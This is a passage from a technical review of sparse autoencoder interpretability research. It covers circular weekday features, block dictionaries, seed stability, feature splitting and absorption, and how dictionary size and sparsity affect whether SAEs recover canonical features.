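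The first SAE represents Tuesday with strengths of 1.07 at 0 degrees and 0.90 at 120 degrees. The second uses 1.07 at 60 degrees and 0.17 at 300 degrees. Both sums equal Tuesday's point, (0.62, 0.78). Both dictionaries reconstruct all seven days perfectly with at most two active latents, and their average L1 penalties differ by about 1%. Any other rotation would also work. The nearest latents in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so none match at a threshold of 0.7, even though the dictionaries span the same plane.

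With more latents, a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 would miss the problem. If each dictionary has four evenly spaced latents in the plane, every latent is within 45 degrees of one in the other dictionary. Their cosine similarity is then at least 0.707, so all the latents match however the dictionaries are rotated.

If the SAE has seven latents and k = 1, the best solution is one latent per day, and rotating those latents would cause errors. So the days have a preferred set of directions, provided nothing lies between them. If the network used the whole circle evenly, seven latents would fit equally well at any rotation. Whether a curve has canonical directions can therefore depend on whether the network uses only separate points on the curve or also the stretches between them.

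The general version replaces each direction with a small subspace:

f(x) = V₁c₁(x) + V₂c₂(x) + … + V_G c_G(x).

The columns of V_g are b perpendicular directions of length 1, and c_g(x) holds the b coordinates of the input within that subspace. Only a few of the G subspaces are active on any input. For any rotation Q,

V_g c_g = (V_g Q)(Qᵀc_g),

so rotating the axes and adjusting the coordinates leaves the contribution to the activation unchanged. An ordinary SAE allows only reordering and rescaling exactly, but *From Plato to Aristotle* notes that an approximate version of this freedom can remain within a group of latents that fire together.

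### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) defined features that need several dimensions, which they called irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes separates it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, like dog breeds. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they used two scores to measure how closely a feature meets each one. The first is the lowest mutual information between the axes at any rotation, meaning how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line.

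Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features by clustering sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing the activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of two scores that measure whether a feature can be split into lower-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues did not know why they found so few interpretable examples.

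They also tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then changed the day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of that token's activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 correctly, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites later work showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without computing with it.

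The interventions show that the plane matters, but not that it lacks preferred directions, because moving between seven fixed day directions would have the same effect. Engels and colleagues had some evidence of continuity, since adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day's activation towards the previous or next day.

Gupta and colleagues reproduced those shifts but doubt that they encode time. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations from one day towards the centre of the circle, not around it. In web text, the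 activations formed seven clusters after the researchers removed the shift that each context caused in all seven days.

They also moved activations around the circle at an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, although part of this pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday names. Steering near the output produced smoother changes, which may explain earlier reports of continuity.

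The circle of weekdays, the best-known multidimensional feature, may be seven one-dimensional features arranged in a circle. Under the strict definition of Engels and colleagues, seven exact spokes would be reducible, because a line along one spoke would contain only a seventh of the data. But weekdays are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour.

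### How SAEs divide up a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also looks at continuous concepts, including years, temperature and colour. It uses "manifold" to mean a curved, low-dimensional shape that activations seem to lie on, and describes three ways an SAE can represent one. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace containing the manifold. In shattering, different latents cover different stretches of the manifold. In dilution, many overlapping latents jointly represent the manifold, and no small group is enough.

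They first planted 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions and trained SAEs with 512 latents. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about k = 4 active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share latents, and with more, the shapes became diluted.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with k from 64 to 256, and added latents one at a time to see how many were needed to reconstruct each shape. Reconstruction stopped improving only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of the shape, which indicates dilution. Some of the latents for calendar years fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

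Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why runs with different seeds learn different latents, since many sets of latents can cover the same curve. That is plausible, but their main experiments don't compare seeds. The circle example also suggests that the explanation has limits, because latents packed closely around a circle would match at 0.7 in every run. Failures to match are more likely when the latents are farther apart or the shape has more dimensions.

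They also compared ways of finding which latents belong to the same shape. They recovered the groups from statistics of which latents fire together or avoid firing together, but not from similarity between decoder directions. The comparison covered only three concepts with three latents each, but it casts some doubt on searches that cluster latents by direction, as Engels and colleagues did.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

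If the units are subspaces, a dictionary could learn them directly. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single latents with blocks of b directions. In two of its three designs, the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors stay active, and the third uses a penalty instead. Selection depends only on these lengths, and coordinates can be negative, so the selection rule favours no axis within a block.

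On synthetic sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, the block dictionaries explained 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The test favours blocks because the data consisted of such shapes and the score matched each shape to a single dictionary unit.

For a real network, the vision model DINOv3, they compared dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to state which blocks are active, their coordinates and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself. Stating which units are active takes fewer bits with blocks. Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while choosing 64 single latents out of 32,768 takes about 664. If each block has four directions, the two dictionaries have the same number of directions, both in total and in use.

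When the directions in each block were perpendicular, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. When the directions were unrestricted, the best size was between one and three dimensions, so an ordinary SAE, which has one-dimensional blocks, sometimes did best. Fel and colleagues caution that the differences near the optimum are small.

The paper's conclusion that concepts in DINOv3 have about three dimensions on average depends on the measure. The figure comes from blocks allowed 16 dimensions, where the total variance was about three times the variance along the strongest axis. When the paper measured effective rank instead, two of the three designs used about 10 of the 16 dimensions.

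In the image classifier InceptionV1, one block responded to curves at every orientation, whereas individual neurons and SAE latents each responded to only a narrow range of them. Fel and colleagues call the many SAE latents an artefact of the method. But the neurons also divide up the orientations, so the SAE isn't the only cause of the division.

The theory behind the method assumes that a block has no preferred axes, so none of this shows that blocks lack them. Fel and colleagues model the coordinates as equally likely to point in any direction within the block. They also suspect that blocks are a poor fit for language.

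### One-dimensional atoms that trace a curve

Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes are compatible with one-dimensional atoms. They recorded the activations of 12 month-related latents on the 366 dates of a leap year, using an SAE with 131,072 latents trained on Gemini text embeddings. Principal component analysis of those activations, without the decoder directions, gave much the same curve as the embeddings. The same analysis of eight colour latents gave a similar match for 374 colours. So the shape can come from which latents fire together, even if their directions are unrelated.

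This shows compatibility but doesn't favour atoms over subspaces. If the embeddings trace a loop and each latent detects one stretch of it, the latents' activations will also trace a loop, as Bhalla and colleagues would expect from latents that tile a manifold. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents and filtered the colours by inspection.

The two accounts differ on where the directions point. Peng and colleagues' theory requires any 2K atoms to be linearly independent, where K is the largest number active at once. If K is at least 2, no plane can contain more than two atoms, and two atoms with non-negative strengths cover less than half of a circle centred on the origin. So if the 12 month latents are atoms, their directions can't all lie in the circle's plane.

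Peng and colleagues offer some evidence that related latents spread out. They expect clusters of similar latents when a dictionary is too small or k is too low, because each latent then blends a shared atom with a specific one. For example, latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio might both include an atom for San Francisco. If the shared and specific parts are perpendicular and equally strong, two blends have a cosine of 0.5. With enough latents, the shared atom should get its own latent and the similarity should fall. Among 22 latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072, which also had twice the k.

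Letter prefixes form a hierarchy rather than a curve, so this result doesn't establish what happens with months or colours. Directions scattered at random around a single plane would also have a median near zero, so the median isn't decisive. Measuring how many dimensions the directions for the 12 months span would be more informative.

### Telling atoms from subspaces

| Test | One-dimensional atoms | Subspaces |
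|---|---|---|
| Dimensions spanned by the latents that trace a curve | Increase with the number of latents | Stay at the dimension of the subspace |
| New SAE seed | Directions return, and so does their span | The span returns but the directions change |
| Blocks instead of single latents, at equal reconstruction | Blocks bundle different atoms in each run, or leave dimensions unused | Blocks agree better than latents do |
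| Dependence between coordinates as the axes rotate | Lowest for one set of axes if the atoms vary independently | May be equally low or high for all axes |

To compare two b-dimensional subspaces from different seeds, a researcher can take an orthonormal basis for each, V and V′, and divide the sum of the squared entries of VᵀV′ by b. The score is 1 for identical subspaces and averages b/d for random ones in d dimensions, which is about 0.003 for planes in 768 dimensions. The two weekday dictionaries score 1, although none of their latents match. Matching a small subspace is a much stronger test than matching a large one, such as the broad region that the unstable latents of Gerasimov and colleagues share across seeds.

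The latents must be grouped using something other than the directions being compared, such as their firing patterns on shared inputs. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. Rotating the axes within a group left its score at 1.00, as it should, but the groups for structural motifs scored low across seeds. Subspaces therefore do not automatically agree, although a different grouping might have scored higher.

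No published work seems to compare the seed stability of block dictionaries and ordinary SAEs. A fair comparison would need the same controls as a test of any constrained SAE, with one-dimensional atoms as the planted features. Blocks might agree better across seeds only because the comparison ignores the axes within each block, so it would also need to gather the ordinary SAE's latents into groups of b and score the groups' spans.

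Block size also matters. In synthetic tests in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), representing a 16-dimensional feature took an average of 1.2 blocks of width 16, or 2.1 blocks of width 8. A 16-dimensional subspace can be split into two halves in infinitely many ways, so if the blocks are too small, SAEs trained from different seeds could learn different blocks, just as ordinary SAEs learn different directions.

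When testing independence, it's better to plot mutual information at every rotation than to report only the minimum, which can't distinguish two independent atoms from a round Gaussian cloud. Two independent atoms usually give zero at their own axes and more elsewhere. The cloud gives zero at every rotation, so its coordinates are independent even though it has no preferred axes. A circle that the network uses evenly gives the same positive value at every rotation.

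Dependence between coordinates is also weak evidence against atoms, because Peng and colleagues expect atoms such as months to have correlated activations. A researcher could look for inputs that break the correlation, such as texts that mention both January and July. If the two coordinates then vary independently, the dependence came from the usual text, not from how the network stores months.

### A canonical decomposition without a canonical basis

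If subspaces turn out to be the units, the canonical object would be a list of subspaces rather than a basis, with a unique way to divide each activation among them. For weekdays, the contribution V_g c_g(x) would be a definite vector, but its coordinates would depend on the researcher's choice of axes.

If the units are subspaces, "unique" would mean unique up to the order of the subspaces and the choice of axes within each, and "complete" would keep its earlier meaning. "Atomic" would mean that no subspace splits further into parts that vary independently or never occur together. The exception is a round Gaussian cloud, which splits into independent parts along any set of perpendicular axes. It would have to count as one unit, even though it is reducible by the definition of Engels and colleagues.

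The condition for unique codes also applies to subspaces. If up to k subspaces can be active at once, their contributions are unique for every possible input only if any 2k subspaces are linearly independent, meaning that none of them shares a nonzero vector with the combined span of the others. If each subspace has b dimensions and the activation space has d, this requires 2kb to be at most d. With three-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, k can be at most 128.

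Researchers could compare two dictionaries by their contributions to the same inputs, without choosing axes. They could remove the weekday contribution or swap it for another day's, but they couldn't treat one axis of the plane as a separate feature. The subspaces can differ in dimension. If a subspace is one-dimensional, its direction is canonical in the original sense, so a network could have canonical directions for some concepts and only canonical subspaces for others.

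## Agreement between dictionaries of different sizes

If a network has a fixed set of atoms, a larger SAE should find the atoms that a smaller one found, plus others. This is a harder test than comparing SAEs of equal size trained from different seeds. Those SAEs have the same shortage of latents, so they may learn the same blends of atoms and match almost perfectly. An SAE with eight times as many latents can represent more atoms separately, so it is less likely to learn those blends.

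The researcher trains SAEs of several sizes on the same network, layer and text, then matches their latents. A latent in the small dictionary may persist in the large one, split into several narrower latents, merge with another into a compound latent, or vanish. A latent in the large dictionary may have a counterpart in the small one or be new. These two comparisons are worth keeping separate, because a large dictionary can keep every latent of the small one and still consist mostly of new ones.

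### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 and the same L1 penalty. They also compared two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so they could move a latent from one SAE to another and measure the change in error, a method called stitching.

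If adding a latent from the larger SAE lowers the smaller SAE's error, the latent is novel: it carries information the smaller SAE did not represent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the latent's information, and the sum now counts it twice. Leask and colleagues call such a latent a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified each latent by its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if this value was below 0.7. For Gemma, they lowered the threshold to 0.4 after checking which similarities coincided with a fall in error.

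Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE, so Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity was above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. For example, a single base64 latent might be swapped for three narrower ones. They moved from the SAE with 768 latents to the one with 12,288 in small steps, first adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups. Both kinds of step lowered the error on average.

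Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 were novel compared with the SAE half its size. Adding them to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%, while the full difference between the two SAEs was 18%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from information the smaller SAE lacked, and the rest presumably came from describing the same things in finer detail. Where the novel latent for "make sure" is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher.

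When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7. Differences between training runs can therefore explain only a small part of the 43% that were novel here, so the smaller dictionary is incomplete. It is harder to say whether every dictionary is incomplete. The error was still falling at the largest sizes, from 1.21 to 1.14 in the last doubling, but this could be because the larger SAE found more features or because it learned more compounds of the old ones.

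### Latents that decompose into other latents

Some reconstruction latents had a high cosine similarity with several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were compounds of those latents. To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE, using each of its 49,152 directions as a data point. This meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction.

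The meta-latents for the "Albert Einstein" latent were science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby decomposed into sports, words starting with R, Ireland and a few others. As a check, GPT-4o-mini was given the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing them with the nearest ordinary latents and retraining the encoder reduced accuracy only slightly.

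The meta-SAE result is good evidence that many latents in the large SAE share parts, but weaker evidence that the network has no atomic feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and with 2,304 meta-latents it could not give each of the 49,152 latents its own part. If the "Einstein" latent were the sum of a part for scientists, a part for Germans and an atomic feature for Einstein, the meta-SAE would pick up the shared parts and leave the atomic feature in the 45% of variance it failed to explain.

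The network might also give related atoms similar directions. A meta-SAE would then find shared parts in directions that aren't compounds. Running the meta-SAE on a planted dictionary with clustered atoms would show how often this happens.

### Splitting and absorption

In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a small SAE. This can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L", and anyone looking for the letter would find both.

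They also described a less visible failure, *feature absorption*, in which a general latent stays off on some inputs because a more specific latent fires in its place. Another Gemma Scope SAE, with about 16,000 latents, has a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear classifier, about a fifth of the general latent's cosine. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of information about the first letter.

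Gemma uses the "starts with S" information in the "short" latent. When the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short", switching off this latent affected the answer far more than switching off any other. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

A toy experiment reproduced absorption with four orthogonal features and an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two feature directions. The SAE could then represent both features with one active latent instead of two, which reduced the L1 penalty.

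Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. In the toy SAE, the latent for feature 0 pointed in exactly the right direction, so matching by decoder cosine would have given a perfect score despite the gap in its activations. Comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes therefore need to match activations as well as directions.

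### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues accept that latents change with size but argue that a stable set of atoms could still lie behind them. Their recovery principle concerns a dictionary with m latents, fewer than the M atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of those shares over all atoms outside the m most common. There is a constant C such that the dictionary recovers every atom with

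pᵢ ≥ C × T(m).

Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the atom's direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. The constant depends on how close the match must be and on the number of active atoms, but not on m or M. As the dictionary grows, the threshold T(m) falls, so a larger dictionary keeps the common atoms and adds rarer ones.

The theorem needs several conditions:

- Every input has exactly K active atoms, and the dictionary uses at most K latents per input.
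- No atom always accompanies another. Whenever one is active, there is at least some fixed probability that any given other atom is off.
- The strengths of the active atoms vary freely between 0 and 1.
- The dictionary satisfies the same isometry condition as in their uniqueness theorem, and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible.

The proof extends the earlier idea of intersecting subspaces to dictionaries with reconstruction error. If a dictionary reconstructs the inputs for one set of K atoms well enough, a single set of K latents must span nearly the same subspace. Comparing the sets that contain a given atom then isolates that atom.

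If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the theorem guarantees only on the order of √m atoms, so quadrupling the dictionary size m only doubles the number guaranteed. Simulated SAEs did much better when frequencies fell off at a similar rate. With 4,096 planted atoms, eight active at a time, and k = 8, about 94% to 96% of latents had a match by activation in every larger SAE.

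A hierarchy breaks the second condition, because "animal" is active whenever "dog" is. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for families of a parent and two children, exactly one of which is active with the parent. In these families, a large enough dictionary has one latent that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child. The theorem doesn't guarantee the latents' directions, since part of the parent's direction can move into the child's without changing which latents fire.

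### Persistence from 512 to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million embeddings from each of two text-embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron. Dictionary size doubled at each step from 512 to 131,072 latents, and k increased from 32 to 128 over that range. They called a latent persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. At size 4,096, 72.6% of latents were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. Matching latents by activation instead of direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

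As a control, they retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a new seed. As a second control, they retrained SAEs of those three sizes with k = 128 for both models. The table gives the Gemini results.

| Size | Larger SAEs to match | Matched in a new seed of the same size | Persistent, original k | Persistent, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
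| 32,768 | 2 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At size 512, almost all latents return with a new seed, but about 40% are missing from at least one larger SAE. This would be expected if having too few latents forces every run to learn the same blends. At size 32,768, only 54.5% return with a new seed, so persistence could hardly be much higher than that, and its lower value is little evidence of an effect of size itself. The requirement also gets easier to meet as size increases, because a latent of the largest size shown has to match in only two other SAEs.

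Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. At sizes of 16,384 and above, a persistent latent was more common than a non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. Larger SAEs also had about as many broad latents as smaller SAEs, but added a long tail of narrow ones. By contrast, clusters from k-means, a standard method for dividing data into groups, became smaller as their number grew.

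These results challenge the idea that all features change with dictionary size. They don't contradict Leask and colleagues on completeness, because persistence measures how much of the small dictionary reappears in the large one, whereas Leask and colleagues asked how much of the large one is new. Under the recovery principle, a small dictionary should be incomplete.

The evidence comes from embedding models, which give one vector for a whole text. Peng and colleagues propose testing the internal activations of language models next. They also did not use a randomised network as a control, and common patterns in the text might persist across dictionary sizes even in a network that had learned nothing.

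### Parent latents that vanish and return

The hierarchical theorem leads to the more surprising prediction that a parent latent that splits as the dictionary grows should come back as it grows further. Peng and colleagues looked for this in three hierarchies: first letters and two-letter prefixes of words, continents and countries of cities, and the classification of living things. For each category they picked the latent that best detected it, then scored it on new examples. The average score at every level of all three hierarchies was highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

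The clearest case is words starting with "a" in the Gemini embeddings. The next table shows how often the best latent for "a" fired on words with each of four prefixes.

| Size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At size 2,048, separate latents had taken over "ab-", "ap-" and "as-". The "ab-" latent's direction was about 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab-" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. This is another case of absorption, but this one went away at larger sizes.

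Peng and colleagues explain the pattern using pets as an example. An SAE with only one latent for cats and dogs learns a blend that fires on both. With two latents, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", and no single latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, but every cat then needs two active latents instead of one. A parent such as "pet" may therefore vanish because there are too few latents or because k is too low.

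When they set k to 128 at every size they tested, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mostly from allowing too few active latents. This weakens the original result as evidence about size, because k quadrupled as the dictionaries grew in those runs. The parent could have returned at 131,072 latents because k was larger.

Parent and child features also coexist more generally. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs from the largest Gemini SAE, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. But their criterion allows the parent to be inactive on up to 30% of the texts where the child is active, so pairs with partial absorption would still count.

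### The wrong number of active latents

Since k can make a parent latent vanish, a comparison between dictionary sizes is reliable only if k is chosen well. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested different values of k on data with 50 planted, correlated features, an average of 11 of which were active at a time. SAEs with k = 11 recovered all 50. With k = 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and with k = 18, some were mixtures but many were still correct.

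When k is too low, the training objective favors an incorrect dictionary. At k = 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary, because a latent that mixes correlated features can reconstruct more of the input. In a smaller experiment, the researchers started training from the true features with k slightly too low, and the SAE moved away from them. They also prove that the true dictionary isn't a local optimum in this case. Lowering k to the correct value during training worked well, but SAEs that started with k too low never fully recovered.

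Two SAEs of different sizes with the same low k could therefore agree on the same mixtures. Persistence alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

It is hard to choose k for a series of dictionary sizes because the recovery principle allows K active latents at every size, but a small dictionary contains only some of the atoms active on an input. If an input has 128 active atoms and the dictionary contains half of them, a TopK SAE with k = 128 has 64 extra activations, which may go to mixtures. This could explain why raising k to 128 reduced persistence for the small Gemini SAEs. It doesn't obviously explain the fall at size 32,768, the only row of the table where k was 128 in all the SAEs compared. For Nemotron, the same change slightly raised persistence at that size, from 38.9% to 41.5%.

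Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the k that gives the lowest average absolute cosine between decoder directions, since latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. This method found the true k in their synthetic data. On Gemma-2-2B, it agreed with the k that worked best for reading single properties of the text from a few latents, and it implied that most SAEs in use have too low a k. The method could mislead if a network's own atoms overlap substantially. A sensible size test would report persistence over a range of k at each size, to show how much the result depends on k.

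### Why an L1 penalty can't keep a parent and its child

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches a much less hopeful conclusion about hierarchies. The theory assumes no atoms. Dorrell examines which dictionaries can be optimal when the loss is squared error plus an L1 penalty, the directions have length 1, the strengths can't be negative, and the codes are optimal rather than produced by an encoder.

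One condition relates the directions of two latents to the second latent's strengths on inputs where the first is off. Subtracting the second latent's mean strength from these and rescaling so that "off" becomes −1 gives a set of values, and the negative of the cosine between the two directions must lie within their range. If the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so the only value is −1. The cosine would then have to be 1, and the two latents would be the same.

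The reason is the same as for "animal" and "dog". Mixing some of the parent's direction into the child's leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the parent's strength. If the SAE adds a small multiple ε of the "dog" direction to "labrador" and rescales the result to length 1, the total strength falls by about εz₂(1 − cos θ), where z₂ is the strength of "labrador" and θ is the angle between the original directions. The total falls at any angle above zero, whatever the size of the penalty, so weakening the penalty won't make the pair stable. The latents can instead become mutually exclusive through absorption, where "dog" is off for labradors, or through splitting, where each breed has its own latent.

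Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data. Violations appeared when the same SAE ran on French text, German text or code, and became more common on layers farther from layer 8. A few odd tokens on which the child fires strongly without the parent can be enough to satisfy the condition, so finding no violations on training-like text is easier than it sounds.

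### Splitting without end

Adding latents can also lower the same objective, because a single latent for a combination, such as "blue square", has a lower penalty than two latents for its parts. Dorrell shows that with unlimited latents, there is an optimum in which no input activates more than one. In that optimum, inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray starting at the SAE's bias vector, and inputs very close to the bias need no latent.

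Dorrell also derives a rule for when splitting stops. If the penalty is 2λ times the sum of the strengths, a new latent can lower the loss as long as any input has an error longer than λ. Two active latents at right angles always leave such an error, because the penalty lowers each strength by λ, which gives an error of length λ√2. Splitting therefore stops only when one latent per input is enough.

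Whether splitting stops at a finite dictionary size depends on the data. Dorrell trained an SAE with 30 latents on points forming a cross in a plane, and only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. Splitting would also stop in the toy network of colours and shapes, once each of the nine compounds had its own latent. If feature strengths vary independently, as the recovery principle assumes, the inputs lie on infinitely many rays and splitting can continue indefinitely.

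### Where the two theories differ

The theories of Dorrell and of Peng and colleagues can both be right because they make different assumptions, even though they seem to contradict each other about whether a large dictionary can contain both "dog" and "labrador".

The first difference is the sparsity rule. An L1 penalty grows with activation strength, so moving part of "dog" into "labrador" always lowers it. A fixed k limits only the number of active latents. If k is high enough for both latents, moving part of one into the other changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents, so the objective stays the same. This suggests that raising k should bring back a lost parent latent, while lowering an L1 penalty should not.

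Peng and colleagues also consider only dictionaries that satisfy the isometry condition. If its constant γ is 0.5, for example, no two latents can have a cosine similarity above 0.75. This excludes Dorrell's wide dictionaries, which need many nearly parallel latents. Ordinary SAE training has no such limit, so a real TopK SAE may be able to learn such latents.

Peng and colleagues assume a finite number of atoms and a dictionary with fewer elements than atoms, while Dorrell assumes nothing about atoms and considers dictionaries of unlimited size. An SAE might recover atoms until it had found them all and then begin to split them. The simulations by Peng and colleagues stop when the dictionary size equals the true number of atoms, so they don't show what happens with larger dictionaries.

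To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could plant a hierarchy of, say, 3,000 atoms with varying strengths, then train SAEs with 750 to 48,000 latents, half with an L1 penalty and half with TopK at the correct k. If Peng and colleagues are right about real training, the TopK SAEs should keep their parent latents at every size above 3,000 and leave the surplus latents unused. If both kinds of SAE keep splitting latents, the theorem's result depends on the isometry condition, which ordinary training doesn't satisfy. If only the L1 SAEs keep splitting them, the penalty causes the splitting.

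The same design would work on a language model, with first letters as the parents. At each dictionary size, the researcher would measure how many tokens starting with S activate the "starts with S" latent, using a range of penalties and values of k. Published results don't yet allow this comparison, because Peng and colleagues used only TopK, and Dorrell's theory and experiments concern L1.

### Nested dictionaries

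Some SAEs are designed to keep their general latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested dictionaries of increasing size, m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, in one run. The i-th dictionary has to reconstruct the input using only the first mᵢ latents. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), this encourages early latents to represent general features and reduces absorption.

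For example, if the smallest dictionary has a "starts with S" latent but none for "short", leaving that latent off on "short" would raise the dictionary's error. The later "short" latent can't reduce that error, because the smallest dictionary doesn't include it.

Persistence within a single Matryoshka SAE isn't evidence for a canonical basis, though, because the small dictionary is part of the large one and all its latents persist by construction. A fair test would compare Matryoshka SAEs from separate runs with different sets of nested sizes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that the design doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

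Nesting may also preserve blends. If the smallest dictionary has room for only one pet latent, the best direction for it combines "cat" and "dog". The smallest dictionary still depends on that latent, however many latents the larger dictionaries add. The researcher's choice of dictionary sizes therefore influences which level of a hierarchy the early latents represent.

### What convergence would look like

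Suppose a layer has 50,000 atoms. SAEs with 65,000, 130,000 and 260,000 latents should then each have about 50,000 distinct latents that fire. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, reason that latents beyond the right number must be dead or redundant, so the rest should either never fire or nearly duplicate other latents. At a fixed k, reconstruction error should also level off at about 50,000 latents. Nearly every distinct latent should have a one-to-one match in each larger SAE, in both direction and activation, and parent latents should still fire on their children's inputs.

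A plateau like this would be strong evidence that the dictionary is complete for that layer and text, but the latents could still represent combinations of features, as with the nine coloured shapes. The researcher would need to raise k and check that the same latents remain, then repeat the comparison with a different sparsity rule.

The results would refute convergence if the number of distinct latents kept growing in proportion to dictionary size while the share that persists fell with every doubling, even among the most common latents. This would count against the atoms rather than the training only if SAEs of the same size agreed across seeds and the pattern held at every reasonable k. Even then, it would refute convergence only over the sizes tested. But the recovery principle predicts that common atoms persist well before the dictionary is complete, so their loss would be a serious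 failure for the theory.

A third possibility is that old latents persist and new ones keep appearing as the dictionary grows. That would support the existence of atoms without showing that any dictionary had found them all. The Gemini results look most like this so far. The number of persistent latents rose from 303 at size 512 to 2,974 at size 4,096 and 15,881 at size 32,768, with no sign of a plateau. But nearly half the latents at size 32,768 don't match across seeds, so we can't yet tell from the curve whether the dictionary is an incomplete list of atoms or has begun to divide them arbitrarily.

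## Whether "canonical" should be relative to dictionary size

The Gemini results showed no natural stopping point for dictionary size, so one response is to look for the canonical dictionary of a given size instead of a single canonical dictionary overall. The toy network of three colours and three shapes is small enough to illustrate this.

### Six latents or nine

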